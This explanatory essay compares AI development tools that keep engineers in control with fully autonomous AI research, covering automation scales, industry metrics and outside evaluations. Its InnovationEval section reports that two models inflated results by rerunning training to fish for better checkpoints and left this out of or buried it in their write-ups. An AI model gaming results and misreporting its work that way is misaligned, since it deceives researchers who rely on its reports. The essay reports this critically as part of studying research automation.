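# AI development tools that keep engineers in control, and the alternative of fully autonomous AI research

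## What separates an engineering assistant from an autonomous research system?

AI development tools use AI models to help people write software and build further AI systems. Some complete a line of code while an engineer types it, while others take a written request, work on it for hours and return a finished change. The companies and researchers who make these tools disagree about the goal. Some want tools that work with engineers, who can follow the steps and redirect them. Others want systems that carry out research and development with little or no human participation, such as the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants to have by March 2028.

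Engineering assistants and autonomous research systems both build on agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a computing cluster. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It passes commands to the tools, returns the results to the model, keeps notes between steps, enforces permissions and lets the user communicate with the agent. An engineer can therefore have much more control over the same model in a harness that stops before every command than in one that runs until the job is finished.

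An engineering assistant and an autonomous research system differ in who chooses the problem, plans the work, acts, checks the outcome and decides what happens next. An assistant is designed for a person to take part in the work, decide what matters and correct the tool along the way. With code completion, for example, a person does all of this and the software helps with the typing. An autonomous research system may choose its own problem or be given one, but it then carries the work through to a result without human participation. The distinction doesn't depend on how capable the model is, since an assistant can use a very strong model and a weak one can run unattended, even if it does the job badly.

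### The work to be divided

Describing how engineers and AI divide the work requires a list of tasks, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides one. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, found O\*NET too broad for AI research. One typical entry, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. The institute's staff therefore compiled more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories, which Envisioning, a website about emerging technology, lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

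A single project can pass through all six. Suppose a laboratory has collected a new set of web pages and wants to know whether training on them would improve its language model.

- Decide: the team commits part of its computing cluster to this question and turns down a rival idea.
- Design: an engineer specifies two training runs that differ only in whether the data include the new pages.
- Build: she writes the code that converts the pages to plain text and feeds them to the model.
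- Run: she starts both runs and watches them.
- Analyse: she compares the two models' test scores and judges whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
- Communicate: she writes a memo that advises her colleagues to adopt the pages or drop them.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over many thousands of steps, and engineers track its progress by the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error that should fall. On the fourth day, the loss of the run with the new pages jumps and stays high, which means the run has become unstable. The cause, in this example, is a bug in the conversion code that turned some of the pages into long strings of one repeated character.

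Epoch AI's scheme puts the repair in the run category, which includes watching runs, catching problems and getting runs back on course. But the bug arose in the build phase, and a careless repair would undermine the analysis. The engineer could stabilize the loss by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and leave the ruined pages in the data. The run would finish, but it would not be fixed for the purpose of the experiment. The two runs would differ in learning rate as well as data, so the team could no longer use the comparison to answer its question.

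Epoch AI's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person leads most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, the AI does large pieces of the task under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The staff call these ratings quite subjective. They also acknowledge that their list describes how people do research now, and that AI systems that can share results in other ways might not need to write the memo.

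### From symbiosis to scales of automation

Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI for an earlier study described their work as a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results, in which hypotheses come quickly but implementation is slow. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider noticed a similar imbalance in 1957, when he kept a record of his working hours. He estimated that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he needed to compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, each of which used a different measure of noise. He spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

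*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour based on a sample of one, which Licklider admitted was inadequate. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the rare situations that no program had provided for. Computers would do the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this partnership from what he called semi-automatic systems, which had started as attempts at full automation and fallen short, so that the people who remained helped the machine more than it helped them. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He wrote that machines might in time outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and that the period in which people and computers did their best thinking together might last 10 years or 500. Advocates of engineer-controlled tools and advocates of autonomous research could both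 quote him, since they differ largely over how much of that period is left and whether to hurry its end.

Engelbart (1963) set a more demanding test in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension that suits their needs and derive solutions. Because this definition includes comprehension, software that repairs the unstable run without helping the engineer understand it does not meet the test.

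Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They ranked ways of dividing control between a person and a computer on ten levels, from full human control to full automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

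A single number can't fully describe how automated a system is, because a machine can be automatic in one respect and manual in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each with its own level. For the unstable run, a program might record the loss and raise an alarm by itself, but only help a little with the analysis by charting the data. The engineer might choose the remedy herself, and the program might then restart the run automatically once she approves. They wanted designers to choose these levels mainly by their effect on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new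 coordination work. Their four stages don't include choosing the problem, which someone else usually does for the operator of a vehicle but which is a large part of a researcher's job.

### Automation and control as two dimensions

The ten levels rest on the assumption that a person loses some control with every gain in automation. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has spent years arguing against it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaces the single scale with two axes, one for how much the computer does by itself and the other for how much control the person has. A design can score high on both.

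Shneiderman's clearest example is a device that gives hospital patients pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors is highly automated, but the patient has no say, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation, apart from a lock that prevents another dose for six to ten minutes. He favours a design with more automation and more control than the plain drip. It keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose suitable doses, gives the patient explanations, and lets hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre.

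Shneiderman does not recommend that corner for everything. An airbag must fire before anyone could approve it, and pianists want to play for themselves. Too much automation can be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that depended on a single sensor. By Shneiderman's account, its designers believed the system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The two crashes that followed killed 346 people. Too much human control can also kill, so some railways have equipment that stops drivers from taking curves too fast.

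Shneiderman's argument succeeds against the one-dimensional scales. It also exposes a weakness in Epoch AI's ratings, which have only one dimension too. The supervisor of a task rated 4 may see every step or only a summary at the end. But the argument cannot establish that a tool for AI research will combine high automation with high human control. Shneiderman reasons from examples, many of them mature devices such as cameras, lifts and thermostats, whose users know what they want and can quickly tell whether they have got it. The engineer may wait hours to learn whether a restarted run is stable, and she cannot tell from a smooth curve whether she chose the right remedy. Shneiderman places complex and poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and he calls for objective measures of control and autonomy that designers did not yet have.

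In practice, an engineer's limited attention links the two axes, because an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour leaves them little time for each. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, partly addresses this by dividing control by time. In an aircraft, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers settle changes to the flight plan by the hour, and managers plan maintenance by the week. Similarly, an agent could monitor the loss every second while the engineer decided once a day which data the model should read. This works as long as the important decisions can wait for the engineer, but the choice between removing the bad pages and lowering the learning rate is important and can come up at any moment.

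### In the loop and on the loop

People who work on automation call the cycle of observing, deciding and acting a loop. A person is in the loop if each step waits for their approval, which an agent's harness usually requests through a permission prompt. A person is on the loop if the agent proceeds by itself while they watch and can intervene. In practice, if the person does nothing, the work stops when they are in the loop and continues when they are on it.

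Controllers, pilots and human factors specialists have long debated whether making the operator a supervisor of automation creates new dangers, according to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. SKYbrary treats the matter as a question of degree. One danger is having very high responsibility but very little to do, which the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described in a growing number of operators' jobs. Engineers can give an AI agent autonomy for some actions and not others, for example by letting it read files freely but requiring it to ask before restarting a job on the cluster.

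### The unstable run at four settings

The table shows how an engineer and an AI divide the work on the same fault at four settings, from code suggestions to an agent that works alone.

| Setting | Chooses the problem | Plans the diagnosis | Acts | Checks the repair | Decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer, with suggested code | Engineer | Engineer |
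| Agent, engineer in the loop | Engineer | Agent proposes, engineer approves | Agent, after approval | Agent and engineer | Engineer |
| Agent, engineer on the loop | Engineer | Agent | Agent | Agent, and the engineer if she looks | Agent, unless she intervenes |
| Agent alone | The team, when it set up the experiment | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, until it reports |

When the assistant only suggests code, the engineer investigates the problem herself. She sees the jump on her chart and suspects the new pages. She writes a script to print the documents the model trained on just before the loss rose, and the assistant completes most of the lines. The repeated characters are obvious in the output. She corrects the conversion code, cleans the data and restarts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the jump. She has seen the evidence herself, including for the explanations she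 tried and dropped, and she can change anything at any point. The work takes perhaps a day or two of her time, and she finds only what she thinks to look for.

When an agent works with the engineer in the loop, she describes the jump to it and asks for the cause. The agent asks to read the log, and she agrees. It then proposes lowering the learning rate. She refuses, because the other run used the old rate, and tells the agent to inspect the data. It finds the damaged pages, and she approves a correction to the code and then a restart. She knows of every action before it takes effect and can refuse or replace each one. She knows less about the possibilities the agent passed over, because she judged its proposals without surveying the evidence herself. She can also approve an action without understanding the problem. Had she been tired or new to the project, she might have approved the lower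 learning rate.

When the engineer is on the loop, she lets the agent proceed and keeps its trace open beside her other work. The trace records the agent's actions, its tool outputs and, where the harness shows it, its written reasoning. Within twenty minutes the agent has read the log, copied the run, lowered the learning rate in the copy and started a test. She knows only what she has read of the trace, so she can stop the agent and give the same instruction as before if she is reading, but the test continues if she is at lunch. When she returns, she can still redirect what the agent does next and discard the copy, but she can't recover the computing time the test has used.

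When the agent works alone, it may have to handle a jump in the loss at three in the morning, while the engineer is asleep. It diagnoses the problem, patches the code or the settings, restarts the run and writes a report. In the morning she reads that the run became unstable, that the agent made a change and that the loss is falling again. The agent has saved a night's work if it repaired the conversion code, but if it lowered the learning rate instead, the new curve may look just as healthy, and either change could appear as a success in a short report. She knows only what is in the report and what she takes the time to find in the logs, if the harness kept them. She can still reject the change, go back to the checkpoint and repeat the run, but it is too late for her to steer the diagnosis. If a colleague has already used the comparison to choose the data for a larger model, she also has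 to reopen that decision.

Even in this last case, the engineer had designed the comparison herself, so she knew why the two learning rates had to match. An autonomous research system would have designed the comparison and written the buggy conversion code as well. The people who received its result would have to work out the purpose of the experiment from the record before they could see that anything was wrong with the repair.

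## What is fully autonomous AI research meant to do, and how close is it?

The case for autonomous research starts from a shortage of labor. Researchers think of ideas faster than they can implement them, according to Epoch AI's interviewees, so a laboratory tests only some of those ideas. A person can look after a few experiments at once, but a company can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow, day and night. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this to lead to "a whole research lab in a data center", with people in charge and setting the goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. With AI, he already finishes experiments in a weekend that once took him a week to code, although he would not yet let it design a complex system.

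In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes two further benefits it hopes for. Automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI so that more people can use it. It could also help with alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because an automated AI researcher could study alignment like any other subject. Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put more weight on this second benefit in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and they think their alignment researchers will need AI that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives.

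The alignment argument depends on how the laboratories use the extra research capacity, and OpenAI itself warns that safety work may not keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for one week of July 2026. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power behind the part that AI carried out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The higher share in AI-driven work mildly supports the argument, but most of the computing power still went to other work. Alignment researchers could also get this help from AI that works alongside them, which the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose under the name co-improvement.

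The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and create enough wealth to end poverty without further damage to nature. He calls the risks tremendous but thinks the benefits outweigh them. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. One example he gives of such safety work is Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied prompts to expose a model's faults so that developers can correct them.

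Clune says he believes self-improving AI is inevitable, but he doesn't defend the claim. Even if he is right, a talented new company could make it arrive sooner, and if safety research needs time, the lost years might matter more than having one more careful developer. His argument works best for people whose work would change how self-improving AI turns out without speeding it up much. Rainbow Teaming is good evidence that AI can help with safety testing, but such a method doesn't require a system that chooses its own research problems.

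### OpenAI's target for March 2028

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Pachocki predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the original goal for 2028 as a system that could conduct research entirely on its own.

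In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki softened OpenAI's wording. They kept the automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, but wanted it to remain steerable, accountable and connected to people. They wrote that by March 2028, AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous, and expected people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

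In September, OpenAI restated its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision". It also said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its earlier goal of building a research intern. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI kept the date, the system's name and the ambition to automate more and more of the research process, but changed how it described people's role. The Decoder read the June post as a retreat from full autonomy. However, the post may have changed the emphasis more than the plan, because Pachocki had already said in March that people should set the goals, in the same interview in which he looked forward to a research lab in a data centre.

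"Supervision" could mean anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly report. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. People could still supervise such a system by choosing the broad priorities and letting it pick questions within them. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, work that AI mostly completes under a person's supervision rates a 4, so OpenAI could meet its target without reaching full autonomy. In a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company said readers should not take its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

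### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

Some researchers have already built systems that go from an idea to a finished paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, present The AI Scientist, which they developed at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and at universities in Britain and Canada. Clune is one of the authors. The system uses existing language models and works in four phases:

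1. It builds up an archive of ideas within a field that the user specifies, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. It writes and runs the code for the experiments, plots the results and takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal.
3. It fills in a blank conference-paper template section by section from its notes and plots, and looks for papers to cite over 20 rounds of searching.
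4. It passes the paper to an Automated Reviewer, another arrangement of language models, which scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection.

In one version, people supply starting code that reproduces a known training run, and the system works through its experimental plan in order. In the other, the system writes its own code and uses tree search, trying several variants of an experiment and branching out from the promising ones. The search has four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove one component at a time to see whether it mattered. Each stage starts from the best result of the previous one. Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher when they let the system run more experiments, which is the advantage that advocates expect from cheap, parallel work.

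The Automated Reviewer, which produced those scores, writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with the real ones for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it reached a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent. Human reviewers had also scored 66 per cent in a 2021 study at NeurIPS, another leading conference.

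Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts, and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer also rejects. The two kinds of reviewer reached the same average in opposite ways:

- Automated Reviewer: (83% + 48%) / 2 ≈ 66%
- Human reviewers: (48% + 83%) / 2 ≈ 66%

The Automated Reviewer would have accepted most of the good papers, but also just over half of those that the conference rejected. The human reviewers would have accepted only 17 per cent of these. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers, so this doesn't refute the finding that newer models produce better ones. But the Automated Reviewer is not a reliable way to decide whether a particular paper deserves publication.

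Yamada and colleagues therefore also turned to human reviewers. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The organisers told the reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The team had planned to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted this one if the team had not withdrawn it.

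The AI Scientist had one paper accepted out of three, which people had chosen from a larger number. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so three typical papers would have yielded about two acceptances. At each stage, the team selected for ideas that fitted the workshop, code that implemented them correctly and ran without errors, and correct formatting. Without this filtering, the system would have produced the same papers among others and at greater cost, as Yamada and colleagues point out, but recognising which papers have working code and a suitable idea is part of doing research, and here people did it. The team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions that year, and listed undeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. An independent evaluation,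 cited in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), also found weak literature reviews and frequent failures in The AI Scientist's experiments.

The workshop result still showed that an AI system could turn an idea into a paper that human reviewers found acceptable. Later systems have produced more papers with higher scores, but AI gave many of those scores. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that tries to improve on recent human work. Its developers gave it 49 problems from papers that ICML, another machine learning conference, had singled out in 2026. People therefore supplied each problem, its datasets and its measures of success. The system proposes a method, runs the experiments and writes a paper. It then puts the paper through a simulated peer review, in which a "rebuttal agent" answers criticism by running further experiments.

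ScientistTwo's review ratings come from AI reviewers. The system revises its papers in response to one of them, ScholarPeer, so its developers aren't surprised that the papers come to score well with ScholarPeer. They report that scores also improve with another AI reviewer, which is some evidence that the system isn't merely tailoring its papers to one reviewer. Still, both AI reviewers may miss the same problems, and people scored only a subset of the papers, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The developers also audited the papers' integrity and found that the code matched the described method in all 49. That addresses one of The AI Scientist's faults, but it doesn't show that the methods are important.

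*SplatLab* (2026) gives another reason for caution about AI reviewers. The system does research on 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for representing three-dimensional scenes. A 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR accepted some of its papers before the developers withdrew them. In a separate comparison, an AI reviewer gave the system's five best papers an average of 3.6 out of 6, and gave 3.5, the borderline between acceptance and rejection, to five human-written papers that had already passed review at CVPR or NeurIPS. Because the AI reviewer rated papers from leading conferences as only borderline, a similar score for SplatLab's papers is weak evidence that they are equally good.

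### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers' use of coding agents. To estimate success rates, the company grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded. The estimates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

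The November update estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. Monitoring is repetitive and has a fairly clear outcome, which may explain part of the difference.

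These are impressive gains for seven months, but they can't all be credited to better models. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have learned what the agents do well. They may also have moved on to harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate the progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents sometimes deliver work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that missed such mistakes would count those tasks as successes.

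OpenAI's best-known figure measures how much work agents do. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the human side of the ratio covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers. The ratio doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people, because ten agents that spend eight hours on the same failed experiment still add ten agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

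By October each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays a day, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to a Russian report on the November update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' contribution of ideas had not grown in the same way. Staff told OpenAI that people were still responsible for most of the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, had developed solutions with an agent, and one credited an agent with important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but doubted that this would last. OpenAI also sorted the agents' September output by Epoch AI's six categories of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal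 share.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the division of labour more directly by applying Epoch AI's ratings to the company's own work, based on internal records such as workplace chats on Slack. Anthropic calls level 3 (AL3) "collaborates" and level 4 (AL4) "leads". Claude leads a task when it does most of the work while a person supervises.

According to Mint, an AI system at AL5, the top level, would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

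A person supervises all of the work counted in the 26 per cent, so the figure is not the share of research that Claude does without people. OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks of a certain length, not a share of the company's work, so the two figures aren't comparable. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as a matter of definitions, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

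### Two tests by outsiders

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make a discovery of the kind that AI researchers publish. Agents must invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that people had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. The models had no internet access and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis.

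Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after comparing scores at similar training times and removing improvements that broke the rules. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying existing methods.

Both models had inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of random differences in the scores. Selecting the best of many runs makes even a useless method look good. If the scores vary randomly along a bell curve with the same average, the best of ten will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing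 in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye can't say whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. In either case, someone who relied on the write-ups would have believed in improvements that did not exist.

Newer models, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Owen and Bye conclude that agents still struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. Their standard is demanding, however, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too. The agents fell far short of one good paper, but a fairer comparison would require knowing how often human teams succeed with the same resources. Owen and Bye also stress that recent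 models do far better than models of a year earlier would have done.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had people judge the agents' research instead of using a score. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked the authors for each paper's main research question. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question, and the original authors reviewed the papers the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents can't find the answers online, and the judges have already spent months on the same problem.

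The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the questions, and the team rejected both papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out why, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives its explanation. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Their own AI reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on.

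The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves, and there were only two papers. These limitations mainly weaken the verdicts. Reviewer bias doesn't explain why an agent would abandon a good idea after one bad test or stop with most of its money left.

### Defined tasks and research judgement

OpenAI's success rates and the outside tests can both be right, because they measure different abilities. A defined task comes with a question that someone has already judged worth asking, and usually with a way to tell whether the answer is correct. In all of the evidence so far, people supplied at least part of this:

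| Evidence | Who chose the problem? | Who judged the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues' workshop papers | The system, within a theme that people set | Human reviewers, after the team had picked three papers |
| *ScientistTwo* | People, from published papers | AI reviewers, and people for a subset |
| OpenAI's success rates | Its researchers | An AI classifier |
| Owen and Bye's InnovationEval | Epoch AI | A performance measure, which Epoch AI then corrected |
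| Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations | The original authors | The original authors |

OpenAI's method also tends to leave out the work that needs the most judgement. The company excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which lets it calculate a meaningful rate, but researchers often can't tell for weeks whether an idea was any good. Public benchmarks have a similar limitation. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful research skill, but the original researchers had already chosen the questions and found the answers.

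Even a high success rate on individual tasks may not carry over to a whole project. Suppose a study consists of five tasks, all of which have to succeed, and an agent completes each one 46 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent will complete the study about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). At 79 per cent per task, the figure is still only 31 per cent. A real agent would do better if it noticed its failures and tried again, but noticing a failure also takes judgement. In the unstable training run of the previous section, the agent that lowered the learning rate had succeeded in bringing the loss down, so it would have had no reason to try again unless it remembered what the experiment was for.

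There is some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. Anthropic tested whether they could choose a better next step than a person had in real research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This counts against the idea that AI can never acquire research taste. But choosing a next step is a short decision within a project someone else has started. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide over six days whether their whole approach was still worth pursuing. They had good ideas and accurate criticism of their own work, but acted on neither.

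## Why build tools that work with engineers instead?

A researcher working beside the agents in the shadow evaluations could have told them to pursue their good ideas and act on their own criticism. This is a good reason to build tools that work with people, but only while agents need the help. People who favour such tools therefore also cite speed, safety, knowledge and responsibility. Their critics answer that competition will push people out of the work anyway.

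### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose building AI that does AI research with people, so that both get better at it. They wrote the paper at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Foerster also co-authored the 2024 paper that introduced The AI Scientist, a system for fully autonomous research. He and Weston contrast their goal with that kind of system because they want AI to improve the quality of research rather than speed up the production of papers.

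They claim that co-improvement is faster than autonomous self-improvement. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI can't yet improve itself without people, and people and AI are good at different parts of research.
2. AI gets better at a skill when developers work on that skill deliberately, as they have done with coding.
3. So far, AI has picked up the skills of a research partner mainly as a by-product of general progress.
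4. If developers worked on those skills deliberately, people and AI together would reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every task, sooner than AI could by itself.

Weston and Foerster support this with the history of the field. Image recognition advanced when researchers assembled ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and others built AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. Later breakthroughs also paired new data with a new method. People reached each of them only after many small results and dead ends, and a good research partner should shorten the search for the next one.

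This history shows that research is slow, but that is also a reason to automate it. Deliberate effort would probably make AI a better partner, but also a better autonomous researcher. Work on coding, for example, has improved both the assistants that complete an engineer's line and the agents that run all night. To show that co-improvement is faster, someone would have to compare what the two kinds of effort achieve. Weston and Foerster don't do this, because theirs is a position paper without an experiment.

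Supporters of autonomous research argue that it could be faster. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), conventional research needs more and more human effort to make progress as the problems get harder. AI that improved the research process itself might avoid this, but the paper says it is unclear how well current methods would work for frontier AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them, says full autonomy could bring the largest gains, perhaps with growth faster than exponential. It also says self-improvement could fizzle out if developers cannot expand feedback and evaluation quickly enough without losing quality.

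Both sides could be right at different times. People speed up research while they can supply something that AI lacks, and they may slow it down afterwards. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so their claim about speed will eventually stop being true, though nobody knows when.

Weston and Foerster's argument for safety depends less on AI's present weaknesses. An autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. If people told it to "solve AI", for instance, it might ignore their needs. People who take part at every step have more chances to notice this and change course. Weston and Foerster also hope that joint research will produce safety methods, such as a theory of machine learning strong enough to prove that a system is safe.

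A chance to correct a mistake only helps someone who notices it. The engineer who approves a lower learning rate because she is tired has taken part in the decision without improving it. If co-improvement really is faster, it also leaves less time to develop those safety methods before superintelligence arrives.

Another problem is that Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", just as the autonomous approach would. But they also envision a world in which people are always a necessary part of decision-making. A system that can improve itself would no longer need people for its research, so they would stay necessary only if someone insisted on it. Weston and Foerster answer that people who have worked on every step will have had more opportunities to guide the result. That is a sensible reason to prefer co-improvement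 as the safer approach, but it would still lead to the same kind of system.

In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He wonders whether researchers who see automated AI research coming are "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers "Perhaps." He doubts that co-improvement will happen, not that it would be better, and he offers little argument beyond his expectation that automation is close. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has since moved in the direction he expected. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and even OpenAI now speaks of AI doing research "in tandem" with its staff, so co-improvement may still describe the next few years quite well.

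Both sides have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic sells the agents that Clark expects to become more autonomous, and Meta competes with the laboratories whose goal Weston and Foerster call misguided.

### Training AI as a research partner

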